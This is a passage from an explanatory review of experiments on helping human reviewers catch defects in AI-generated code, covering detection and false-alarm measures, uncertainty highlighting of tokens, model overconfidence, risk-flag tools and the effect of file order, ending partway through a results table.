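# Experiments on making human review of AI-generated code more thorough

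## How an experiment shows that code review has become more thorough

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. On GitHub and similar platforms, the author submits the change as a pull request, which someone must approve before the change goes into the shared code. The reviewer reads a diff, which shows the lines added and removed, and then approves the change, comments on it or asks for corrections. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) cites a survey of 165 managers and 873 programmers at Microsoft in which both groups gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. Review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team.

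Code changes are increasingly written by coding agents, AI systems that plan a change, edit files, run tools and submit the result. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that practitioners worry these changes take much less effort to generate than to review. Under that pressure, a reviewer may check shallowly, skimming the diff and approving plausible-looking code without working out whether it does what it should. If the code is wrong, the approval is overreliance, which means accepting incorrect AI output. Researchers have tried to counter shallow checking by adding highlighted code, risk warnings, compulsory questions and other features to what the reviewer sees. It is hard to judge whether any of these works, because a reviewer can appear more careful without finding more errors.

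### What the records of real reviews show

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined pull requests from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough mark of popularity. Of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents, 61.38% had no recorded review. However, in repositories that received both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 28.92% of the agents' pull requests went without review, compared with 34.52% of the human-written ones. People visibly took part in reviewing similar shares of the two (30.1% and 30.8%).

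Among pull requests that got any review, humans alone reviewed 8.08% of the agent-written ones and 25.21% of the human-written ones; the rest involved an AI reviewer. Instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, made up 25.92% of human comments on agent-written pull requests and 1.63% of those on human-written ones. Excluding these instructions and commands to other automated tools, people left roughly 0.6 comments per reviewed agent-written pull request and 1.1 per reviewed human-written one. These counts still include remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

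These results do not show that people read agents' code less carefully. Duma and colleagues had to count silent approvals as no review, though a maintainer may read every line before approving. They also did not control for the size or difficulty of the changes or assess the quality of the reviews.

An approval does not show how thorough a review was. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a fintech startup, describes a reviewer who approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. The platform logged two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. To find out whether reviewers catch defects, someone has to know beforehand where the defects are.

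### The usual experiment

Experimenters put defects into the code themselves so that they know which ones reviewers should find. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, used a design typical of the field. They wrote a Java change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long, that belonged to no existing project, so no participant could already know it. According to the documentation in one file, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 received a 10% discount, but the code tested for levels *above* 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. In another file, a missing `break` statement made British orders fall through to the default case, which doubled their shipping cost.

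The 106 participants, 72 of them software developers, read the change in an ordinary two-pane diff. The researchers asked them to review as they normally would and did not mention any defects. A defect counted as found if a participant left a remark close to it that clearly described the problem. One researcher judged the remarks and another checked the judgements. 52 participants found the discount error, 50 found the missing `break`, and 30 found neither. Researchers wrote the code by hand before present-day coding agents existed, but the results give some idea of how much ordinary reviewers miss in a small change.

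Fregnan and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions, which differed only in the order of the files. Random assignment matters because programmers vary so much. If participants could choose whether to use a new review tool, the keener ones might all choose it, and their diligence would be mistaken for an effect of the tool. Random assignment tends to spread diligence and experience evenly across the groups, so a difference too large to be luck can be attributed to the tool. This works only if the groups are large enough, and Fregnan and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 92 people.

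In other experiments, each person reviews some changes with the tool and some without it. Comparing people with themselves keeps differences in skill from affecting the result, so the experiment needs fewer participants. But reviewers would remember defects they had already found, so each round needs new code of similar difficulty. The experimenters also have to vary whether people start with or without the tool, because people learn and get tired as they go.

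Some experiments add a time limit so that every group spends the same number of minutes and none can find more defects simply by reading for longer. The limit makes the experiment less realistic, because reviewers at work can stop whenever they like, and stopping early is a large part of shallow checking. A newer problem is that participants in the comparison group may secretly ask a chatbot for help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this among the threats to this kind of trial.

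### Four measures

The detection rate is the share of real defects that reviewers find. A reviewer who rejects everything scores 100%, so an experiment also needs to measure the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct code that reviewers wrongly report as defective.

The number of defects reviewers find and the number of false alarms they raise can change independently. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) compared a group reviewing pull requests that mixed several unrelated changes with a group reviewing pull requests that kept them separate. The second group raised significantly fewer false alarms (p = 0.03), but the groups did not differ significantly in the number of defects they found. Counting only defects would therefore have missed the benefit of separating the changes.

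Review time, the third measure, is the cost side: minutes per change, or per defect found.

The fourth is sensitivity, usually written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". It comes from signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well someone tells a signal from background noise, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to people who supervise AI. For code review the formula is

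d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives 0, a rate of 84% gives about 1, and a rate of 5% gives about −1.64.

The formula assumes that every change leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. The suspicion levels for correct changes form a bell curve, and those for defective changes form a second curve of the same width, further to the right. The reviewer reports any change whose suspicion level exceeds a personal threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves is d′, and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that a person cannot distinguish signal from noise when d′ = 0. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate but does not change d′. The criterion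 c = −½[z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)] measures the position of the threshold. A lower c means that the reviewer needs less evidence before reporting a defect.

A false alarm rate can be hard to calculate because it requires a count of the correct items that the reviewer could have reported. Counting them is simple when people accept or reject whole changes. When they write free comments on a long diff, it is unclear whether the items are lines, functions or files, so an experiment may be able to report only the number of mistaken comments. Very small experiments can also produce rates of exactly 0% or 100%, which have no finite z-score.

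### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, reviewers judge 100 changes, 20 defective and 80 correct, without an intervention. They then judge comparable changes with it.

| | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, of 20 | 8 (40%) | 11 (55%) |
| False alarms, of 80 | 4 (5%) | 12 (15%) |
| Minutes per change | 10 | 14 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| Criterion c | 0.95 | 0.46 |

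d′ fell from −0.253 − (−1.645) = 1.39 without the intervention to 0.126 − (−1.036) = 1.16 with it, even though detection rose from 40% to 55%. The reviewers flagged more code, both good and bad, but did not get better at telling the two apart. The share of their reports that were right fell from 8 of 12 to 11 of 23. If they had kept their original sensitivity and only lowered their threshold until they raised 12 false alarms, the model predicts that they would have found about 64% of the defects, or nearly 13 instead of 11.

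The extra time comes to 400 minutes for three more defects, about 2.2 hours each, and that is before the authors spend any time answering eight more mistaken complaints. This might still be a good bargain for software that controls a pacemaker. Yet the team could perhaps have had the same benefit by telling reviewers to be stricter, with no new tool at all. (In a real experiment, counts this small would be too noisy to establish the fall in d′ or the rise in detection.)

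*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found that people given AI recommendations accepted answers on less evidence, though their performance did not change significantly. The experiment used word puzzles instead of code, and 290 people in the UK judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, one group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation, and three groups saw recommendations that GPT-4 had generated in advance, set to be right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups. However, the criterion, which measures how much evidence people need before accepting a theme, was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups with recommendations than among people working alone. Knowing more about the task was associated with higher sensitivity but had no effect on the criterion. The participants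 were lay people solving puzzles, so it is unclear whether experienced programmers would be equally susceptible.

### Why time, confidence, comments and quizzes are poor substitutes

In the same experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw a bare recommendation, but they showed no significant advantage in d′. Fregnan and colleagues likewise found that the time a participant spent on the review did not predict whether they found either planted defect. A shorter review is also hard to interpret, because the tool may have made checking easier or the reviewer may have given up sooner.

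Reviewers' own impressions are also weak evidence of thoroughness. When Fregnan and colleagues asked whether a file's position had affected the chance of spotting the discount error, 72.6% said no, although it had. People who misjudge what affects their reviews may also be wrong about whether a tool made them more thorough, and their confidence in a verdict may be misplaced.

Comments are probably a popular measure because they are easy to count. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that people read more closely, but they could equally mean that the code was worse or that the agents needed repeated instructions. Requests for changes are ambiguous in the same way. At the fintech startup, they rose from 2.7% to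 5.2% of pull requests after the company added a gate before merging, and *Who Approved This?* rightly does not infer from this how closely anyone read.

Quiz scores measure whether the reviewer understands the code. But a reviewer could correctly answer that a customer at level 3 gets a 10% discount and still not notice that a customer at level 2 gets none. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, because a substitute measure that is easy to score may not capture the ability in question. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives speed as an example of a metric that can improve without any gain in human skill. A quiz may be the right test for an intervention meant to spread knowledge through a team, but it cannot establish that fewer defects get through.

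### Two accounts of shallow checking

The interventions rest on two different ideas about why people check shallowly. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) starts from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, effortful kind. It argues that people rarely analyse each AI suggestion and instead rely on a general impression of how competent the system is. Adding an explanation may increase this reliance, because people can take its mere presence as a sign of competence. The proposed remedy, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can see or accept the AI's answer. It reduced overreliance in the paper's experiment, in which participants chose healthier ingredients for meals.

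Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain from checking, though not necessarily consciously. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will skip both and accept the answer. Their maze experiments support this, since people overrelied less when explanations were easier to check or when correct answers paid more. If so, code reviewers need an easier way to check, such as a display of the values a program produces when it runs, or a stronger reason to make the effort.

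The two accounts overlap, and Vasconcelos and colleagues describe cognitive forcing as a way to change the effort involved. But the accounts have different implications for reviewing a long, difficult diff. If reviewers miss errors because they rely on quick impressions, a compulsory pause or question should help even when the code is as hard to check as before. If they miss errors because checking takes too much effort, the same pause may lengthen the review without changing the verdict. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that cognitive forcing made people less willing to accept the AI's *correct* answers, so fewer accepted errors do not by themselves show better judgement.

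## Highlighting the tokens a programmer is likely to change

If people skip checks because checking is laborious, showing them where to look should help. A spell checker does this by underlining suspect words. A similar display for AI-generated code could mark the places where the model was uncertain, using probabilities the model already computes. A language model writes code one token at a time (a token is a word, a symbol or part of one), and at each step it assigns a probability to every candidate token. The probability of the token it then writes is called the generation probability. OpenAI's online playground had an option to colour tokens by this probability.

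Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, knew of no experiment on whether such highlighting helps, so they ran one with 30 programmers. They suspected that generation probability was the wrong quantity to show. When a new variable could have many good names, or a function could be written correctly in several ways, the model gives each option a low probability even though none is a mistake. It can also give a wrong token a high probability. Programmers want to know which tokens they will have to change, and predicting that takes a separate model, called an edit model.

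### Two sets of highlights for the same code

The researchers chose three easy exercises from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. In June 2022 they had OpenAI's Codex model write a Python solution to each, and all three were faulty. "Ugly Number" asks whether a number has any prime factors besides 2, 3 and 5. Codex got the overall logic right but used the wrong function name and keywords that do not exist in Python. "Most Common Word" asks for the most frequent word in a paragraph, excluding banned words. Codex's solution had two small errors. "Base 7" asks for a number in base-7 notation. Codex added an extra "0" to every answer, so 8 would come out as "110" instead of "11".

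To build the edit model, the researchers asked nine other programmers to repair these solutions. They had unit tests, which are short automatic checks that code returns the right output. Six people worked on each exercise, and a token's edit probability was the share of the six who changed, deleted or commented out any part of it. The edit-model display highlighted every token that at least four of the six had edited, 203 characters in all. The comparison display highlighted tokens with a generation probability below 0.694, a threshold the researchers chose because it marked about the same amount of code, 205 characters.

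The two displays coloured very different places. Low generation probabilities clustered where a new piece of code began, at words such as `class`, `if` and `return`, and on comparison operators and new variable names. In "Ugly Number", the generation-probability display coloured the correct word `def` but not the invented keyword `end`. In "Most Common Word", it coloured one of the two errors, along with a comment and some correct code. The edit model marked only the two errors, and the program needed no other corrections.

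The two displays' highlight totals match only when the three exercises are combined. Most of the edit model's highlights were in "Ugly Number", and it highlighted just one character in "Base 7", so "Base 7" looked far more cluttered in the generation-probability display. One participant said that the generation-probability highlights appeared every two or three lines and that he ignored them as noise. Some of that display's disadvantage may therefore come from the number of highlights as well as their position.

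The 30 participants in the main experiment worked for a large American technology company. Half had written Python for more than five years, and 16 had never used an AI code completion tool. Each person did all three exercises, one without highlights, one with generation-probability highlights and one with edit-model highlights. The order and the pairing of exercises with displays were randomized. Participants had ten minutes per exercise and could run the code and the unit tests whenever they liked. The researchers had registered their nine hypotheses in advance.

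### Faster repairs, but no clear gain in correctness

| Mean result | No highlights | Generation probability | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per exercise | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| All tokens left unchanged | 79.3% | 79.8% | 75.3% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other tokens left unchanged | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |
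| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

People were about 10% faster with the edit model than with generation probabilities (p = 0.003). They were also about 40 seconds faster with the edit model than with plain code, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). Times with generation probabilities and plain code did not differ significantly (p = 0.511). People added significantly fewer characters with the edit model than with plain code (p = 0.010), and no other difference in characters added was significant. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as a sign of less effort, but note that a programmer who wrongly believed the code was correct would also add very little.

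The share of unit tests passed did not differ significantly between displays (p = 0.145). The edit model scored highest and generation probability lowest in each of the three exercises, so there may be a real effect that 30 people were too few to establish. Experience made a larger difference than the displays. Across all conditions, participants with more than five years of Python experience passed 51.5% of the tests, and the four with less than a year passed 8.3%.

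Most of the tokens marked by the edit model were wrong, so programmers would have changed many of them anyway. To see whether highlighting had an effect, the researchers compared how often people left the same tokens unchanged with and without it. People left 53.5% of the edit model's tokens unchanged without highlighting and 35.3% with it. For tokens with low generation probabilities, highlighting made little difference (76.8% without and 73.9% with). Participants evidently acted on a highlight when they could see something there worth changing, rather than editing whatever was coloured.

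The published averages suggest that the highlights did not stop people from editing unmarked code, although they could have drawn attention away from it. The table shows that people left 87.1% of the edit model's unmarked tokens unchanged but only 79.3% of tokens in plain code, a significant difference. However, the 79.3% includes the faulty tokens that the edit model would have marked. The averages imply that the edit model marked about 23% of all tokens, and that people with plain code left about 87% of the other tokens unchanged too. This correction is rough because it ignores the slightly different mix of exercises in each condition.

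### The missing case in "Base 7"

In "Base 7", the edit model highlighted only the superfluous "0". Deleting that character makes the program pass every unit test, but the program is still wrong because Codex left out the code for one edge case, which the tests did not cover. The highlight was accurate, but highlighting can only mark code that exists, so it could not show this omission.

Three of the nine people who saw the edit model's highlight submitted a program with this gap. So did three of the ten with generation-probability highlights and two of the eleven with plain code. In their discussion, Vasconcelos and colleagues write that participants often dealt with the highlighted errors and submitted their code without repairing the omission. The counts bear out that people missed it, but they do not show that highlighting made them miss it more often. (All three groups may include people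 who ran out of time before they had working code, in which case the omission was more common among those who got the tests to pass.)

The people who made this mistake with the edit model's highlights submitted after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 7.53 for those who made it with plain code and 9.05 for those who made it with generation-probability highlights. The researchers see a possible sign of overreliance on the highlights but call the analysis inconclusive. Each average comes from only two or three people.

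The interviews give better grounds for concern, because several participants said they took the absence of a highlight to mean that the code was correct. "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted," one said. Vasconcelos and colleagues concede that people who used to trust the code too much might now trust the highlights too much instead. Reviewers could then find more of the highlighted defects and fewer of the others. A proper test would plant defects both inside and outside the highlighted code, but this experiment had only one clear case of a defect that wasn't highlighted, and it was unplanned.

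### From repairing code to approving it

The researchers acknowledge that the edit model in this experiment is close to a best case. It recorded where six colleagues had already found faults in the same solutions, so it did not have to predict anything about unfamiliar code. A real tool would mark some correct code and miss some errors, so its benefit would probably be smaller.

The ten-minute time limit, by contrast, makes the differences in time look smaller than they were, because someone who would have needed fifteen minutes was recorded as taking ten. With plain code and with generation probabilities, 70% of participants reached the limit, compared with 44% with the edit model. The limit also affected the test scores. In "Base 7" and "Most Common Word", everyone who submitted early passed all the tests, so a low score mostly meant that people had run out of time, and the share of tests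 passed is largely another measure of speed.

On "Ugly Number", however, participants who finished early passed all the tests when they had plain code, but on average only 50% of the tests with highlights from the edit model and 33% with highlights based on generation probabilities. Only 8 to 11 people did this exercise in each condition, and fewer finished early, so the pattern may be due to chance. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people who finish sooner with highlights have checked the code properly.

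Repairing code also differs from reviewing it. The participants could run tests and learn from a failing one that something was wrong, so the highlights only had to help them find it. A reviewer looking at a pull request whose tests all pass must first suspect a defect. Because all three solutions were faulty, the experiment could not measure false alarms on correct programs, so sensitivity cannot be calculated.

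The errors are also dated. Running the program once exposes an invented keyword, so a coding agent that runs its own code would normally fix it before a person saw the change. The omission in "Base 7", the error that the highlights could not show, is more like what is left for a human reviewer to find.

### What programmers wanted from the display

Even the edit model's highlights got only a neutral rating for usefulness, 3.92 out of 7. Participants complained that the colour showed where to look but not what was wrong, or whether to delete something, add something or rewrite the whole line. When asked to rank the three tools, 13 participants put the edit-model version first, 9 the plain one and 8 the one with generation probabilities. Their comments suggest that they were mostly judging the quality of the code itself, which depended on the exercise.

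Vasconcelos and colleagues then showed participants five mock-ups of other designs. Participants disliked a single confidence score for the whole solution, because they would still have to search for the error whether the score was 80% or 90%. Almost everyone disliked exact percentages for individual tokens. Several liked darker and lighter shading, which would let them start with the most doubtful places in a long piece of code. Participants also wanted to adjust how much the tool highlighted, and many asked for an explanation of what caused the uncertainty.

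One mock-up offered alternatives to a highlighted token. Most participants saw little use in it, since they could type a small correction faster than pick it from a menu, but they thought that alternatives for a line or block might help. *HiLDe* (2025), an extension for VS Code, offers alternatives for single tokens but adds the explanations that participants had wanted. The model judges whether an alternative would make a meaningful difference, which should filter out harmless uncertainty about variable names. The extension describes that difference in words, and if the programmer picks the alternative, the model rewrites the code that follows. However, *HiLDe* is for someone writing code with a model, who can still steer it, whereas a reviewer usually receives a finished change.

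### Highlights for code nobody has repaired

Vasconcelos and colleagues propose training a general edit model on the records of tools such as GitHub Copilot, which track how programmers alter the code they accept. One difficulty is that people also change code for reasons of style. A more serious one is that an error nobody notices leaves no edit in the records, so the model would learn to leave such errors unmarked. These are the errors for which a reviewer most needs help. (Risk flags based on a project's history have a similar blind spot for defects that nobody reported.)

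In *R-U-SURE?*, Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023) predicted edits without using records of past edits. They had a language model write 31 versions of the same completion, chose the most probable one to show to the programmer, and treated all 31 as guesses at what the programmer might want. Their program then searches for the set of highlights that would be most useful on average across these guesses.

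In the simplest form of their scoring rule, a token that the programmer keeps earns 1 point if it is unmarked and α points if it is marked. A token that the programmer deletes costs 1 point if unmarked and β points if marked. Both α and β are less than 1, because a mark prompts a second look, which wastes some time on correct code but makes wrong code easier to fix. If a share q of the versions keep a certain token, marking it is worthwhile when

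qα − (1 − q)β > q − (1 − q), which means q < (1 − β) / (2 − α − β).

With α = 0.7 and β = 0.3, the paper's example values, the rule marks any token that remains in fewer than 70% of the versions. The full method must also line up versions of different lengths and limit its marks to sensible units such as whole expressions. Unlike ordinary highlighting, it can put a small mark between two tokens where code may be missing.

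Johnson and colleagues tested the method on 45,000 examples from code files in Java, JavaScript, C++ and Python. They hid part of each file, had the model complete it and checked whether the highlights covered the tokens that differed from the original. They scored the highlights with F1, which combines the share of highlights that were correct with the share of differences that were highlighted. Their method scored 72.14 out of 100, compared with 64.38 for the best threshold on generation probability. But the test counted every difference from the original file as an edit, even if the completion would have worked just as well, so it measured how well the highlights predicted a programmer's wording and only partly how well they identified defects. No programmers tried the highlights in this test.

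Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, came closer to locating defects. They gave 1,775 programming problems to GPT-4o and to a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and tested the answers. GPT-4o solved 46% of the problems. For each failed program, two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, proposed repairs using the failed tests and, where one existed, a correct solution. The researchers kept the smallest repair that passed all the tests. If no repair passed, they compared the failed program with the correct solution instead, or dropped the problem if there was no correct solution. They counted every token that the repair changed as wrong, along with any token directly after a point where the repair inserted code, so that omissions were also marked.

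These labels don't depend on whether a person noticed the error, but they do depend on the tests, which would not have caught the missing case in "Base 7". The repairs that the stronger models wrote for GPT-4o's failed programs changed 39% of the tokens on average. Even a perfect highlighter would mark much of such a program, and the programmers in the 2023 experiment preferred no suggestion at all to one full of highlights.

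The researchers then compared four ways of estimating the probability that a line is correct. The first used the generation probability of the line's least probable token. The second had the model write five more versions and counted how often each token reappeared. The third asked the model to rate every line. The fourth used a probe, a small predictor trained on the internal activity of a language model as it processes the code. The probe can use a different model from the one that wrote the program. For GPT-4o's code, the researchers used Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

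Their main measure starts from the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for a correct line and 0 for a wrong one. The skill score then compares this with a lazy forecaster who gives every line the same probability:

skill = 1 − (Brier score) / (p(1 − p))

where p is the overall share of correct lines. If 80% of lines are correct, the lazy forecaster has a Brier score of 0.16, and a method with a skill of 0.2 has 0.128. Zero skill means that the method adds nothing to the average. The table also gives the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct line gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guesswork. The results are for lines written by GPT-4o, after the researchers had used some labelled examples to correct general over- or underconfidence in the skill figures.

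| Method | Skill, all problems | AUC, all problems | Skill, functions from GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation probability | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Five more versions | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Asking the model | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Probe, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Probe, 7 billion parameters | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.05 |

Generation probability was the weakest method overall, in line with the experiment on programmers. The probes did best on all problems together, but the last column is more relevant to code review because it covers functions from popular GitHub projects instead of short exercises. When the researchers trained the probes only on the other kinds of problem and tested them on these functions, the probes lost most of their predictive ability. Part of their success on the mixed set may come from recognising which *problems* are hard, since GPT-4o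 solved 85% of one set of exercises and only 24% of the GitHub functions. Writing five more versions of the code held up best. This method doesn't need access to the model's internals, but generating the extra versions costs money.

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, a master's thesis by Klassert (2026), separates locating the error in a program known to be wrong from finding faulty lines in a mixture of correct and incorrect programs. On the first task, probes placed the point of failure among their three most suspect lines 81% of the time in the best setting. The second task was much harder. Klassert suggests that a tool should first estimate whether the whole program is wrong and only then rank its lines. Without the first step, a tool that marked three suspect lines in every program would give reviewers false alarms on all the correct ones.

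Trials from 2025 and 2026 that test such highlights with human reviewers are hard to find. Gros and Devanbu did not show their estimates to programmers. They cite the 2023 experiment as evidence that developers benefit from accurate highlights, and say that further study is needed on how to display the estimates.

### When the model is confident and wrong

A display based on a model's own uncertainty misses mistakes the model makes with high confidence. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, examined how often this happens in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested how well 17 measures of uncertainty, taken from the generated code or from repeated attempts, ranked failing programs above passing ones on two sets of short Python problems. The best measure for each model and problem set had an AUC between 0.598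 and 0.696, and no measure was best in every case.

The least confident tenth of the tokens in each program are roughly the ones that a generation-probability display would colour. On one set of short problems, the OpenCoder model gave these tokens an average probability of 0.550 in correct programs and 0.542 in incorrect ones, a difference well within chance. On BigCodeBench, a harder set in which programs must use existing software libraries, the average was higher in incorrect programs for two of the four models. CodeLlama's least confident tokens averaged 0.602 in correct programs and 0.730 in incorrect ones, so a display that coloured low probabilities would tend to mark its correct programs more heavily.

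Rescaling the probabilities does not solve this. For CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, rescaling improved the Brier score from 0.856 to 0.061 and gave the right average probability, but it hardly helped to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. The model solved only 6.5% of the problems, so predicting 6.5% for every program would score about equally well, and the skill score was 0.001.

Further training can also make a model more confident in programs that fail. Training OpenCoder to follow instructions raised the average token probability in its failing programs from 0.8685 to 0.9224, but did not clearly change how well confidence separated failing programs from passing ones. The same kind of training improved the separation in DeepSeek-Coder, though only to an AUC of about 0.57. A confidence threshold chosen for one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next.

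Rathnasuriya and Yang mostly asked whether uncertainty reveals that a program is wrong, rather than whether it points to the faulty line in a program known to be wrong. They also used small models, and they leave open whether larger commercial models or coding agents that test and revise their work behave the same way. They did find that the internal activity of two models differed between passing and failing programs, which fits the better results of probes in the other studies.

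These findings count against a proposal in *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) that teams could review code more lightly when the model was highly confident in it. The policy would have had some basis on one of the easier problem sets, where 65.79% of the tenth of CodeLlama's programs with the highest confidence were correct, compared with 46.0% of all its programs. On BigCodeBench, none of the roughly 114 programs in the most confident tenth passed the tests, whereas a random selection of the same size would have included about seven correct ones.

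## Risk flags and file order in code review

Token highlights direct a reviewer's attention within a piece of code. Other tools direct it across a whole change, by warning that the change is risky or by setting which file the reviewer sees first. The controlled experiments on risk warnings and file order used human-written code, so their results are only indirect evidence about pull requests from coding agents.

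### How Gherald scores a change

Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, tested Gherald, a prototype that uses a project's history to warn reviewers about a change. In their example, a junior developer makes a ten-line fix to a file that has often had bugs. The fix is small and the diff does not show the file's record or the developer's inexperience, so a busy reviewer may approve it quickly.

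The researchers first tried JITLine, an existing model that predicts which changes will introduce defects. On the history of Apache Commons Lang, a library of Java helper functions, only 30% of the changes it flagged had introduced a defect, and it flagged only 12% of all the defect-introducing changes. It also could not explain its warnings well. Gherald therefore shows separate risk percentages for the author, files and methods (Java's name for functions) involved in a change, with the figures behind them, instead of an overall prediction.

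The author's score is

author risk = 1 − (project experience + recent activity + file expertise) / 3

where each term lies between 0 and 1. Project experience is the number of changes the author has made to the project, divided by the highest value in the preceding six months. Recent activity is similar but gives a change that is *t* years old a weight of 1/(1 + *t*), so a year-old change counts half. File expertise reflects the author's share in earlier changes to the same files. An author with values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0 would have a risk of 90%.

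For each file, Gherald calculates

file risk = log(C + 2) × (B + 1) / (C − B + 1)

where C is the number of past changes to the file and B the number of past bugs, both weighted by age in the same way. The fraction grows as bugs make up more of the file's history, and the logarithm raises the score of files that change often. With C = 4, a file scores four times as high if B is 3 as it does if B is 1. Methods have the same formula. Gherald averages the scores within a change and divides by the highest value of the preceding six months. A file risk of 80% therefore means 80% of the highest recent score and says nothing direct about the probability of a defect. Some students in a pilot study found the scores hard to understand, and the researchers rewrote the explanations.

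The author formula could mislead reviewers of agent-written code. It scores authors higher the more changes they have made, so an agent that submits hundreds of changes would look like an experienced contributor even if its code was bad.

### Risk awareness, defects found and defects per hour

Yu and colleagues selected seven real changes to Apache Commons Lang. Five had introduced bugs that developers later fixed, and two had no known defects. Each participant received three changes, two defective and one without a known defect. They first ranked the three by risk and then reviewed them one at a time for functional defects, knowing that a change might contain none. The researchers matched two groups on experience and showed Gherald's scores to only one of them.

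They recruited graduate students at the University of Waterloo and people from Java forums and social media, none of whom worked on the project. Of the 90 people who finished, the researchers kept 48, well short of the 106 they had aimed for. They removed, among others, people who reported no defects without opening the diff and people who finished unusually fast. This makes the data cleaner, but it also takes out some of the shallowest reviewers, whom such a tool most needs to reach. (Fregnan and colleagues likewise dropped people who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes.)

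| Mean result | Without Gherald (22 people) | With Gherald (26 people) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of changes ranked correctly | 53% | 77% | 0.012 |
| Known defects found | 12% | 30% | 0.03 |
| Known defects found per hour | 0.71 | 1.38 | 0.0503 |

The first row measures awareness of risk as the share of pairs, out of the three that three changes form, that a participant put in order of actual defect density. Random guessing gets 50% on average, so people without Gherald did hardly better than chance. But the researchers deliberately chose changes for which Gherald's assessment agreed with the defect density, so participants could score well by copying the display. The improvement therefore does not show that they understood the code better.

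The second row is stronger evidence of thoroughness, because Gherald does not reveal what the defect is or which line it is on. Thirteen of the 26 people with Gherald found at least one known defect, compared with five of the 22 without it. The published averages work out to 16 of 57 possible defects found with Gherald and 6 of 49 without. Most of the people who found a defect had changes that only handled text. Among people who also had a change involving hexadecimal or octal numbers, three of nine with Gherald and one of seven without found a known defect.

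The statistical tests were one-tailed, meaning they were only for whether Gherald helps. A two-tailed test, which also allows for harm, would roughly double the p-values. The result for awareness would still be significant, but the p-value for defects found would be about 0.06. The experiment had so few participants that a larger one is needed to confirm the gain in detection.

It is also unclear why Gherald would help. Yu and colleagues expected reviewers who recognised a risky change to examine it more carefully and so find more defects. Yet across all 48 participants, the correlation between risk awareness and the share of defects found was only 0.07. Perhaps the display made people more suspicious of every change, so that they reported defects more readily without getting better at telling defects from sound code. This cannot be checked from the published results because they include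 no false alarm rate. The researchers counted only known defects and excluded all other reports from the analysis.

The third row, defects per hour, just misses significance even on the one-tailed test. It also largely repeats the second row, since the two measures had a correlation of 0.94. On average, known defects found per person were about 2.3 times as high with Gherald, but defects per hour were only 1.9 times as high, so the people who found defects with Gherald may have taken slightly longer. The paper does not compare the two groups' review times directly.

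The warnings were accurate by design, so the experiment did not test how reviewers respond when a tool flags harmless changes or misses dangerous ones. Yu and colleagues cite studies in which developers ignored between 35% and 91% of the bug warnings from static analysis tools, which search code for known patterns of error. Reviewers might soon ignore risk flags too if the flags were often wrong.

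### The same defect in the first file and the last

GitHub and similar platforms already steer reviewers unintentionally by listing the files of a pull request alphabetically. Fregnan and colleagues tested whether position matters by showing half of their reviewers the file with the discount error first and the file with the missing `break` last. The other half saw these two files in the opposite positions. The researchers renamed the files so that both versions looked like an alphabetical list.

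| Defect | Found when in first file | Found when in last file | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount error | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0.011 |
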